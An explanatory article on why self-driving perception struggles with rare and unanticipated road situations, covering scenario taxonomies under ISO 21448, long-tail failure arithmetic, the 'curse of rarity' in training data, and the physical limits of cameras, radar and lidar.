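# Perception coverage for rare and unanticipated road situations in self-driving systems: the limits set by sensors and data storage

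## How a self-driving system perceives the road, and what counts as a rare situation

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a person. It needs a constantly updated picture of the vehicle's surroundings, and engineers call the process of producing that picture perception. Such systems learn mostly from data on ordinary traffic. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) points out that this leaves developers with systems tuned to routine, while situations that are rare in the data have consequences out of proportion to their share of it. This is already a practical concern. Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, reported in February 2026 that robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox were expanding into new markets amid headlines about mishaps and serious safety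 incidents.

### From the object to the brake

Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane ahead. Daylight reflects off it into a camera, where a chip collects the light for a small fraction of a second and turns it into a grid of numbers, called a frame. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which produces a set of points in three dimensions. A radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast the reflecting surface is approaching. All three sensors sample the scene, taking readings only at certain moments and in certain directions, so they miss whatever falls between readings.

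A neural network, a program that developers fit to large numbers of examples, then turns the readings into a form that a driving program can use. This is often a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". A second program, called a tracker, links the objects from frame to frame to work out their speed. The list of classes may not include some objects, such as a mattress, so some developers also have the network estimate occupancy. It divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and computes the probability that each cell contains something, regardless of class. A planner takes the objects or the occupied cells, predicts how they will move, and chooses a path and a speed, which the motors and brakes carry out.

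The planner has no access to the road except through the picture. ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", and applies the same description to human drivers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats these flaws as unavoidable for any system with external sensors.

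The picture also has to be ready in time to brake, and the time available depends on the car's speed. Suppose the system takes half a second from the first usable reading to applying the brakes, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It stops in about 23 m from 50 km/h and about 78 m from 100 km/h. If the first usable reading of a mattress comes at 40 m, the slower car can stop before reaching it, but the reading is far too late for the faster car.

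End-to-end models change the middle of this chain. Developers train one network to turn sensor data directly into a planned path, so they don't have to decide in advance that the planner will receive boxes with class labels. The sensors and their sampling stay the same. But unless the network also outputs objects or occupancy, engineers cannot easily tell whether it represented the mattress or steered around it for some other reason. Opinions differ on how this approach affects driving in unfamiliar situations. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that it helps a vehicle work through scenes it has never encountered. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, suspects that it makes bad behaviour harder to train away, though he labels this as speculation.

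### Who watches the road, and which roads

A gap in the system's perception matters more when no person is also watching the road. ISO uses the standard scale of automation levels from SAE, an engineering society. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the human driver monitors the road the whole time, even if the system does all the steering and braking. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. From Level 4, where driverless operation begins, the system must also provide its own fallback. If it cannot finish the trip, it must bring the vehicle into a safer state, for instance by stopping.

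If a driver-assistance system misses a mattress in the road, the driver may well see it. This protection is weaker than it looks on paper because drivers can stop paying attention. ISO lists falling asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system as an example of misuse. A driverless car has no driver on board to notice what the system misses. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who help the vehicle over a data link, but, as Koopman stresses, the vehicle has to request help first, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases where it should. A vehicle that hasn't detected the mattress won't request help in avoiding it.

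The operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the domain is what the developers wrote down, including conditions of the system itself, such as what its sensors can do. Only Level 5 systems have no such limits. A narrow domain can exclude whole classes of hazards, such as those caused by snow or found on motorways, but rare situations still occur within it. For example, a system limited to dry city streets and speeds below 60 km/h can still encounter a mattress on the road. Conditions can also move outside the domain during a trip, as when snow starts to fall. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that someone must therefore keep the vehicle within its domain, by default the system itself. Perception must then also detect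 when the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain.

### Rare and unanticipated

A situation is one real occurrence on the road, and a scenario type is a class into which engineers sort situations. Only types can be rare or common, because every situation is unique when described in enough detail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also warns that "case" can mean anything from a driving situation down to a changed patch of an image. A claim that something "almost never happens" is therefore vague unless the scenario type is specified.

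Rare means that a type seldom occurs. Unanticipated means that it is absent from what the developers listed, trained on or tested. The first is a fact about the road and the second a fact about the developers' work, and all four combinations exist:

- **Common and anticipated:** a car standing still in the lane ahead.
- **Rare and anticipated:** a tree falling onto the street 50 m in front of the vehicle, which ISO prints as an illustration of an "event".
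- **Common and unanticipated:** people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman reports that an early perception system had trouble detecting them, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.
- **Rare and unanticipated:** a pedestrian in a reflective costume, the example that Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, give of something engineers have never seen and so never designed for.

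Unanticipated situations are hard to illustrate, because someone has already anticipated any example that appears in print. Situations can also move from one category to another over time. E-scooters were once new to the streets and later became common, but a system whose developers last collected data before the scooters arrived would encounter them every day as an unanticipated type.

How difficult a situation is does not depend on how rare it is or whether developers anticipated it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a rare case need not be hard, even if nobody saw it during development. It adds that a network may be unable to learn some cases from a single kind of sensor, such as a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden. School buses are common and familiar to every developer in the United States, yet Tech Brew reports that Waymo's vehicles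 have had trouble with them.

The popular terms do not match the categories in this scheme. "Long tail", the simplest, describes a distribution in which very many types are each rare, whether or not developers foresaw them. "Edge case" has at least three meanings. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a definition that covers novel or rare situations needing specific design attention, which includes both the falling tree and the first e-scooters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reports a narrower usage, in which an edge case must be both uncommon and novel. Koopman does not require rarity, defining an edge case as anything the training data under-represents and treating every mistake by the vehicle as proof of one unless the equipment was defective.

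Koopman's version is useful because it stops a company from blaming an incident on bad luck by calling it "just an edge case". But if every error shows under-training by definition, the term cannot distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors with another cause, such as a detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses the same pedestrian in the next.

A "corner case" is usually defined by how the situation comes about. Rahmani and colleagues report a distinction in which an edge case pushes one parameter to an extreme, such as very low visibility, whereas a corner case combines several values that are normal on their own, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. Koopman illustrates such a combination with a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car stops and then drives on, but if a construction worker is holding it,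 the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. Other authors use the term differently. *A-Eye* (2022) cites a 2019 definition by Bolte and colleagues that requires an unpredictable relevant object in a relevant location. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) starts from the gap between all possible driving scenarios and the collected training data. It separates semantic corner cases, which involve new kinds of object, from co-variate ones, a term that in machine learning generally means that the input's appearance changes while the categories stay the same. "Rare" and "unanticipated" are clumsier terms, but their meaning is easier to understand.

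### Known, unknown and hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, and calls it hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. This happens when a triggering condition in the scenario exposes a weakness in the system, either a gap in its specification or a technical limit. In the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The inaccurate perception is the weakness, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition. A scenario is therefore hazardous only in relation to a particular system, since the same sign is harmless to a car that identifies it correctly.

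Crossing "hazardous" with "known" gives four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's requirements. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it by changing the function. For area 3, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. Discovering an unknown hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and successfully fixing it moves it to area 1. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. Developers can therefore discover many scenarios and still leave most of the risk unchanged.

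In the standard, "unknown" means unknown to people. Becker, in a conference paper on the standard's 2019 version, takes the word to mean not known when the system is designed, while *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) takes it to mean not known when the safety analysis begins. Knowledge also varies between people. For example, a safety analyst may know that it sometimes snows in a region for which the developers collected no snow data.

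Madala and Do add two more owners, the vehicle and the individual machine learning model, and show that the two can differ. A model trained only on traffic signs cannot recognise pedestrians, but a second model in the same vehicle may be able to. A vehicle whose software ranks its cameras above its lidar may ignore a pedestrian that the lidar detected correctly. A model can also generalise and handle a situation that none of its developers thought of. That scenario falls in area 4, and because nothing goes wrong, nobody may learn of it.

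### Perception coverage and the ways it fails

Perception coverage is the share of situations in the operating domain, weighted by how often they occur, in which the system detects what matters for driving and represents it correctly, early enough to act. It equals the sum of p(s) × c(s) over all situation types s, where p(s) is the probability of meeting a situation of type s and c(s) is the fraction of those situations that the system perceives correctly and in time.

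High coverage can still mean many failures. If a car meets ten situations per kilometre that call for a response, and its coverage is 99.99 per cent, it fails once every 1,000 km on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 200 km a day, fails 200 times a day. The main weakness of the figure is that it doesn't show how many of those failures do harm, so a fatal type of situation that occurs once in ten million situations hardly changes it. Coverage is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over types of situation that nobody has listed. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that ISO 21448 offers no metric for how completely a set of test scenarios covers the real world.

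Perception can fail on the mattress in four ways.

*Not registered.* No usable signal reaches a sensor, because a truck hides the mattress, say, or because it lies beyond the sensor's range.

A situation is *registered too late* when the signal arrives after the last point at which braking would have helped. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models late detection separately from perception failure, and finds that errors in the driving policy, the part that chooses the action, are the main source of accident risk. But this result is of little use for judging the risk of late detection, because the model assumes that no accident can happen before the detection arrives.

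Sometimes the mattress is in the sensor data but the software does not recognise it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because the glare or odd angle that spoils one frame usually spoils the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed one frame in ten would have a one in a hundred trillion chance of missing fourteen in a row. An engineer can therefore learn little about long runs of misses from an average error rate.

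In a *recognised but misjudged* case, the software detects something but gets its class, position, speed or meaning wrong. For example, it takes the mattress for a flat sheet of cardboard, or a road sign for a car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests counting very large errors of this kind as failures, like missed objects, and adds that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a great deal of data.

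A planner can still make a bad decision when the perception system gives it a correct and timely picture. If the system detects a mattress in the road and the planner swerves into a cyclist to avoid it, the fault lies outside perception coverage.

Developers can only repair a failure they learn about, and they may miss one for three reasons. The vehicle may not record the data, because nothing triggered it to save those seconds. The data may be recorded but not kept. Reichenbächer and colleagues list storage capacity, wireless bandwidth and the protection of personal data among the limits on what production cars can contribute. Or the data may sit in an archive where no one looks for it. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, head of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. The company built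 a search system to find that part.

The two sets of failures are connected. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for anomalous scenes while the car drives and starts a recording for later retraining when it detects one. If both the monitor and the rest of the software fail to detect the mattress, the car drives over it without recording it.

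## Why no list of driving situations can be complete

Perception coverage is a sum over all types of situation, so the obvious way to secure it is to write down every type and test the system on each. Work under ISO 21448 roughly follows this plan, with a catalogue of scenarios that grows as developers discover and fix new hazards. The argument that nobody can finish such a catalogue goes like this:

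1. The kinds of situation a car can meet have no upper limit.
2. Whether the system fails often depends on a detail that the list leaves out.
3. The kinds missing from the list, though each is very rare, together occur often enough to matter.
4. Therefore, a system can pass every test on a finished list and still fail too often on the road.

A list of driving situations can still be useful, and a car can be safe without a complete one. But finishing a list does not show that coverage is adequate.

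Engineers have no agreed way of telling when a list is long enough. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries. The specialists could extend a collection of scenarios with road recordings or AI-generated variants, but none reported an established method for deciding when it covered enough. Some relied partly on experience, and one described staged releases with mileage targets. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the group may not represent the industry. But *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of 186 papers, also identifies coverage of rare or critical cases as an uncertainty that affects safety claims.

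### Counting the combinations

If engineers describe each situation by 20 factors, such as the type of road, the height of the sun and the clothing of the nearest pedestrian, and allow five values for each, there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 3 million years, and adding a twenty-first factor would raise this to about 15 million.

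Actual collections are tiny by comparison. *Ozone* (2026), which presents a software platform for transport research, describes a library of 125 long-tail test cases based on 14 categories of road hazard. Even a deliberately simple example in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), with five factors of two values each, produces 32 categories.

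Many of the combinations are impossible and most of the rest are harmless, so the huge number overstates the problem. But to rule them out, engineers must know which factors affect the system, and they often learn this only from a failure. The number is also too low in one respect, because it allows only five values for the height of the sun, which varies continuously. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that any division of a continuous quantity into steps is arbitrary. If glare blinds a camera only when the sun is between 7 and 9 degrees above the horizon, tests at 5 and 15 degrees will miss it.

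Software testers rarely try every combination anyway. They often test every pair of values instead, on the theory that most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. Twenty factors with five values each form 190 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750 value pairs. One test covers 190 of these, so at least 25 tests are needed. A random test has a 1 in 25 chance of covering any given value pair, so after 208 random tests the expected number of uncovered pairs is below one, and some set of 208 tests must therefore cover them all. At one test a second, running that set takes about three and a half minutes.

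Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests, but it covers only factors that someone has listed. If nobody listed who or what is holding up a stop sign, as in Koopman's example of the construction worker, the car could pass all 208 tests, or even all 9.5 × 10^13, and still drive off too early. Pairwise testing can also miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

Nobody can complete the list of factors either. Tech Brew reports that Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, illustrates the difficulty with a disco ball away from a dance floor. Many of Koopman's examples are more ordinary and depend on local knowledge: chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on a Friday evening, students running across a busy road from the bus just before class, and Halloween. He concludes that the number of edge cases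 is infinite for practical purposes.

### What a category leaves out

A list of driving situations is easy to complete if its entries are broad. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this approach, that a theoretically infinite number of scenarios can fall into a finite set of categories. A new situation that resembles a known category then counts as familiar. The single category "anything on a road" would cover every situation. But the broader a category is, the less an engineer can infer about its other members from a successful test on one of them.

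*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a joint in the middle. The system had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracker followed the front half and ignored the back half. Any list of driving situations would include "bus ahead", but this failure depended on the joint. Developers can add "articulated bus" to the list after the crash, but they still won't know which detail will matter in the next failure.

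The detail that causes a system to miss an object may be in the object's surroundings. Koopman's slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) show a detector missing a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle, though people, poles and dark vehicles are all common. An object's meaning can also change with context. Koopman notes that a hand-held stop paddle means "stay stopped" when a crossing guard extends it and nothing when it hangs at the guard's side. He also asks whether a car would still recognise a student as a pedestrian if the student's T-shirt had a stop sign printed on it.

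Engineers can split broad categories into narrower ones, but then they need more data. Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network to sort recorded highway traffic into catalogues of different sizes. They used a model called the coupon collector's problem to estimate how much data it takes to call a catalogue complete, and they discuss a trade-off between that amount and how well the categories group the traffic. Their network describes a scenario by the positions and speeds of the vehicles in it. This works well for predicting traffic movements, but two scenes that differ only in glare, or in what is lying on the road, get the same description. A catalogue can therefore be complete for planning and have large gaps for perception. Roßberg and colleagues make a related criticism of catalogues based on tags that experts define in advance, since these cannot reveal a scenario that no tag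 covers.

Another way to complete a list is to end it with "other". *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of long-tail driving, sorts recordings into 14 types, from animals and road debris to work zones and emergency vehicles, and the last is "other safety-relevant cases". This category is useful for sorting existing recordings, but an engineer can't use it to decide what to test because it doesn't describe any situation.

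Even full coverage of a list leaves the remaining risk unknown. Zhao and colleagues explain that coverage criteria measure which parts of the space of possible inputs the tests exercised. They do not estimate the system's overall safety, which also depends on how often each part occurs on the road.

### How rare surprises add up

Developers could safely ignore the unlisted kinds of situation if, even taken together, they hardly ever occurred. Koopman uses two hypothetical cases to show why this depends on the number of kinds. In both, a car meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles on average, and the developers drive a billion test miles. The first case has 100 equally frequent kinds of surprise, and the second has 100,000.

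| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Each kind occurs once per** | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| **Surprises during the test** | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| **Kinds seen at least once** | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1,000, or 1 per cent |
| **Rate after fixing every kind seen** | close to zero | one per 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developers see each kind repeatedly in testing and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000, the same amount of work fixes about 1,000 and leaves 99 per cent, so the average distance between surprises grows only from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of driving. Before any repairs, the two test fleets would report the same failure rate, but the first would keep running into the same problems, while nearly every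 problem the second found would be new.

Reality could easily lie between the two. Suppose that half the surprises come from 50 of the more frequent kinds and half from 50,000 of the rarer ones. The first billion miles then roughly double the distance between surprises, to 2.02 million miles, which gives the developers good reason to feel encouraged. A second billion miles raises it only to about 2.04 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, an abstract from 2018, Koopman warns that such a distribution could prevent a simple "drive/fail/fix" process from ever reaching acceptable safety. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, goes further, claiming that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. The mixed case suggests that this claim is too strong, because fixing problems one by one helps a great deal until the frequent ones run out.

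These calculations assume that every fix works. Koopman doubts this and cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If fixes often fail, even the case with 100 kinds becomes difficult.

The argument's weakest point is that nobody has shown how heavy the tail of driving situations is. Koopman's figures are illustrations, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail" on the slide that introduces it. Koopman and Wagner (2020) write in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might be economically infeasible if the tail is heavy. They add that events that each occur once per 100 million miles can together occur much more often. Any one of these events has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 million miles of recordings, so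 a developer with that much data would miss more than a third of them.

Conventional software provides some evidence that real systems can have such a tail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many of these would hardly improve reliability. Self-driving systems run different software in a different environment, so the study makes a heavy tail of driving failures plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

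### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the available data contains very little information about such events. They call this the curse of rarity and see it, rather than the shape of the distribution, as the essential problem. The curse applies even to Koopman's case with 100 kinds, where the developers could complete their list but would have only about ten examples of each kind after a billion miles.

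At each step in training a neural network, the training program calculates how the network's parameters should change to improve the result for each example in a batch. It then averages these corrections and applies the average, which is an estimate of the gradient. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one. In the other 99.9 per cent of batches, the correction reflects only routine driving and random noise.

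Liu and Feng put this into a theorem. Let *p* be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and suppose that routine examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The gradient can be estimated from the whole batch, or with the contribution of every routine example set to zero. Both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/*p* times that of the second. If *p* is one in a million, the first method needs at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision. The theorem also assumes that the size of a correction does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. It is less plausible later, because once a network has mastered routine driving, a critical example should produce a much larger correction than a routine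 one, which reduces the difference in variance. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing the problem than for estimating its size in a particular network.

Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception, common classes often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods of rebalancing data usually handle ratios below about a thousand to one. Sequences of errors that can lead to a crash are even rarer in the data than single errors.

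The same shortage affects testing. Road tests must cover enormous distances to produce enough critical events for a statistical judgement, and simulations need very accurate models of other road users. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), a longer version of the argument, gives the example of a model that gets the probability of some behaviour wrong by one in 10,000. That error would be small in most applications, but it is a hundred times larger than the probability of a one-in-a-million event that engineers want to measure.

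The same version describes a "dilemma zone", in which developers cannot deploy cars widely because the cars are not safe enough, and cannot make them safe enough without data from wide deployment. Robotaxi fleets have grown since 2022, which has eased this problem. But Liu and Feng point out that learning gets harder as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer of the events developers could learn from.

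One remedy Liu and Feng propose is to train mainly on the rare events. Developers must then decide which events to include, which Liu and Feng describe as challenging. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. The early part of a crash recording may also contain nothing critical. For perception, this selection has the same problem as a list of driving situations, because engineers can only select events that they or their software recognise as important.

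### Narrowing the domain, generalising, or stopping

A company can shorten the list by restricting where and when its cars drive. If the operating domain fixes 10 of the 20 factors, about 9.8 million combinations remain, and testing them at one per second takes 113 days instead of 3 million years. This is probably the most effective single measure, and it also reduces the number of dangerous situations. But it works only for factors that someone thought to restrict. No operating domain can exclude disco balls and mattresses, because a company cannot know which streets will have them.

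A car can refuse to start a trip in a snowstorm, but an event such as a power cut can also put it outside its domain when it is already on the road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* stresses that the car then needs an acceptably safe response, even at short notice. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, describes how a December power outage in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis and snarled traffic across the city.

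Another proposal is to replace the list with generalisation, a trained network's ability to handle situations it has never encountered. People learn to drive this way. Liu and Feng observe that people typically need less than a hundred hours of training, and suggest that models with better reasoning might also manage without examples of every danger. This is the best objection to the argument from enumeration, and it is right in one respect, since a system doesn't need a complete list to drive well.

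How well a network generalises to a new situation depends on where that situation lies relative to its training data. Koopman imagines a system trained on dry and rainy roads. A damp road after a shower falls between the two, and the network might arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen road lies outside both, so the training data may give the network no basis for a response. Koopman adds that people also meet unfamiliar situations, but they often notice that something feels wrong and reduce the risk while they work out what to do.

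Mobileye argues in its article *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* that more data brings only slow gains. Each rare case appears only a handful of times, and in most scenes the recording shows just one of several safe choices the driver could have made. Together, these make the signal weak and noisy. Mobileye sells driving systems and has a commercial interest in how people see rival approaches, but its point about scarce examples agrees with Liu and Feng's.

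Developers who rely on generalisation also have to prove that it works. They can withhold some rare situations from training and test the network on them, which gives useful evidence about similar situations. But this tests only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Koopman makes the same complaint about closed test tracks and simulation, which cover only "things you have thought of". Developers therefore still need something like a list of situations for the safety argument, even though it is no longer part of the design.

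A simpler rule would be to treat anything the system cannot recognise as an obstacle, and to brake or steer around it. This would help with the mattress if a sensor registers it in time. It would do little for the stop sign on the pole, where the car may recognise every object but still misunderstand the scene. It would have helped with the articulated bus only if it also stopped the tracker from discarding the back half. Some hazards don't look like obstacles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, which can look much like a flat road.

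Stopping can also create risks. The same paper reports that San Francisco's emergency services first counted 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and later 74. Some of the vehicles had stopped to reduce the risk of a crash. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents led to an injury, but a car that blocks a fire engine transfers the risk to people elsewhere. A system that treats every drifting plastic bag as a solid object will also brake hard in front of following traffic. Developers therefore have to decide which unrecognised objects the car should stop for, and this requires some knowledge of what those objects are.

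### A list goes out of date

Even a complete list of driving situations would go out of date as the environment changed. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) objects to the traditional argument that a system is safe "in a given operating environment", because a self-driving car's environment changes and nobody has fully defined it. He gives unexpected types of vehicle as an example.

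New kinds of situation would keep appearing while developers made the list. In Koopman's favourable case, with 100 kinds of surprise, developers need a billion miles to see each kind about ten times. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 22 years to cover that distance. By then, the earliest recordings would lack many of the vehicles, signs and habits found on the streets. A fleet ten times as large would need a little over two years, which gives large operators a real advantage, but new situations would still appear in that time.

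The car also changes, usually faster than the road. New software can make an old list wrong even on streets that haven't changed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in the operating environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. He tentatively suggests that updates may come weekly.

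## What cameras, radar and lidar can and cannot register

Longer lists and better training help only if an object affects the sensor readings. If an empty road and a road with debris on it produce exactly the same readings, a program must give the same answer for both, however well its developers trained it.

More often the readings differ slightly, and the program has to weigh that difference against how common each possible cause is. Suppose debris produces a certain dark smudge 20 times as often as bare road does, but only one stretch of road in 10,000 has debris on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given smudge is debris are about 20 to 10,000, or 1 to 500. A car that braked for every such smudge would brake needlessly about 500 times for each time it braked for debris. A weak signal is therefore a bigger problem for rare objects than for common ones.

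Context and motion can supply some of the missing information. A lorry ahead with a loose load makes debris more likely. As the car approaches an object on the road, the object fills more of the image, and debris that stands up from the road shifts differently from a flat stain. But the car loses stopping distance while it gathers this evidence.

### Debris at 100 metres

A piece of debris 0.2 m high at a distance of 100 m spans about 0.115 degrees. A camera with 32 pixels per degree records it in fewer than 4 rows of pixels. A lidar scans in lines, and if these are 0.1 degrees apart, about one of them hits the debris. If the lidar is 1.8 m above a flat road, neighbouring lines meet the road about 10 m apart at that distance. The debris then appears as a short row of points at 100 m instead of slightly further away. Debris half as high would fall between two lines in about four out of ten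 positions.

With the same 0.5 s reaction time and 6 m/s² braking as in the mattress example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 15 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 90 m to stop. If the first reading comes at 100 m, the software has 10 m, or a third of a second, to collect more evidence before it must start to react. If it starts to react only when the debris is 50 m away, the debris fills about 7 rows of pixels, but the car will hit it at about 79 km/h.

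A narrower lens gives more pixels per degree but covers less of the scene. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) tested a camera that spreads 2,880 columns of pixels over 20 degrees, or 144 per degree. It would record the debris in about 16 rows. The same chip behind a 90-degree lens has 32 pixels per degree.

### Cameras

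A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. It does not measure distance, which software must infer from an object's size, its motion or a second camera. To be detectable, an object must differ from its background in brightness or colour by more than the noise. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. Debris that is 5 per cent darker than the road stands out in a single pixel by day but disappears in the noise at night. Averaging over several pixels reduces the noise, but a small, distant object covers few pixels. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

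A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. A scene at a tunnel exit or under a low sun may exceed this range. A saturated pixel has the same value whatever is in front of it, so software cannot recover the missing detail. In tests by Smith and colleagues, the camera began to overexpose the white parts of its target as daylight changed on a foggy morning.

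Glare can also spoil parts of the image that are not too bright, because light scatters inside the lens. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights affect driver-assistance cameras, lists manufacturing flaws and microscopic scratches among the causes. It notes that earlier research mostly measured image quality, often with steady street lamps, and left the effect on object detectors underexplored. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) examines a camera that monitors the area behind a reversing truck. It concludes that simulated glare is unreliable because the real effect depends on the lens design, its coatings and the strength of the light. The study therefore also used a scale model of the truck under a real low light source.

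Dirt or a water droplet on a camera lens hides the same part of the view in frame after frame, so taking more pictures does not help. The car may drive a long way before the obstruction clears.

### Radar

Radar measures an object's distance from the time its radio waves take to return, and the object's speed from the change in their frequency. Car radars usually work at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Darkness has no effect on these waves, and fog weakens them very little because its droplets are far smaller than the wavelength.

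Because of its long wavelength, radar also measures direction imprecisely. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 cm wide, this is about 2.2 degrees, or 4 m at a distance of 100 m, which is wider than a typical lane. Two objects in neighbouring lanes can therefore appear as one unless they differ in distance or speed.

Radar also cannot use speed to tell a stopped lorry straight ahead from the drain covers, signs and bridges along the road, because to a car moving at 30 m/s they all approach at 30 m/s. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) mentions steel bridges and tin cans as things an expert might examine when studying false radar detections on a highway. Developers can suppress returns from stationary objects to prevent false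 braking, but this may suppress the lorry too. Speed also doesn't help much with a pedestrian who crosses directly in front of the car, because hardly any of the pedestrian's motion is towards the radar.

Ordinary radar processing keeps only the returns that exceed a threshold, which leaves very few points per object, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026). Leitgeb and colleagues trained a network on much fuller radar data from K-Radar, a public collection of 35,000 frames with radar, lidar and camera recordings. The network's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, was 56.8 for cars and 5.4 for pedestrians. They attribute the low pedestrian score to pedestrians' weak radar reflection, interference from larger objects and a shortage of pedestrians in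 the data. More recordings could fix the shortage, so the score does not show the physical limit of radar.

### Lidar

A lidar pulse takes about 0.67 microseconds to travel to an object 100 m away and back. By timing pulses sent in many directions, the sensor accurately measures distance and therefore shape, even in complete darkness.

The strength of a lidar return from an object large enough to fill the beam is proportional to the object's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. The lidar that Smith and colleagues tested has a stated range of 220 m, the distance at which a target reflecting 10 per cent of the light still produces at least three returns. For a surface that reflects a quarter as much, 2.5 per cent, the range halves to about 110 m. Dark debris at 100 m, hit by a single line, is close to that limit.

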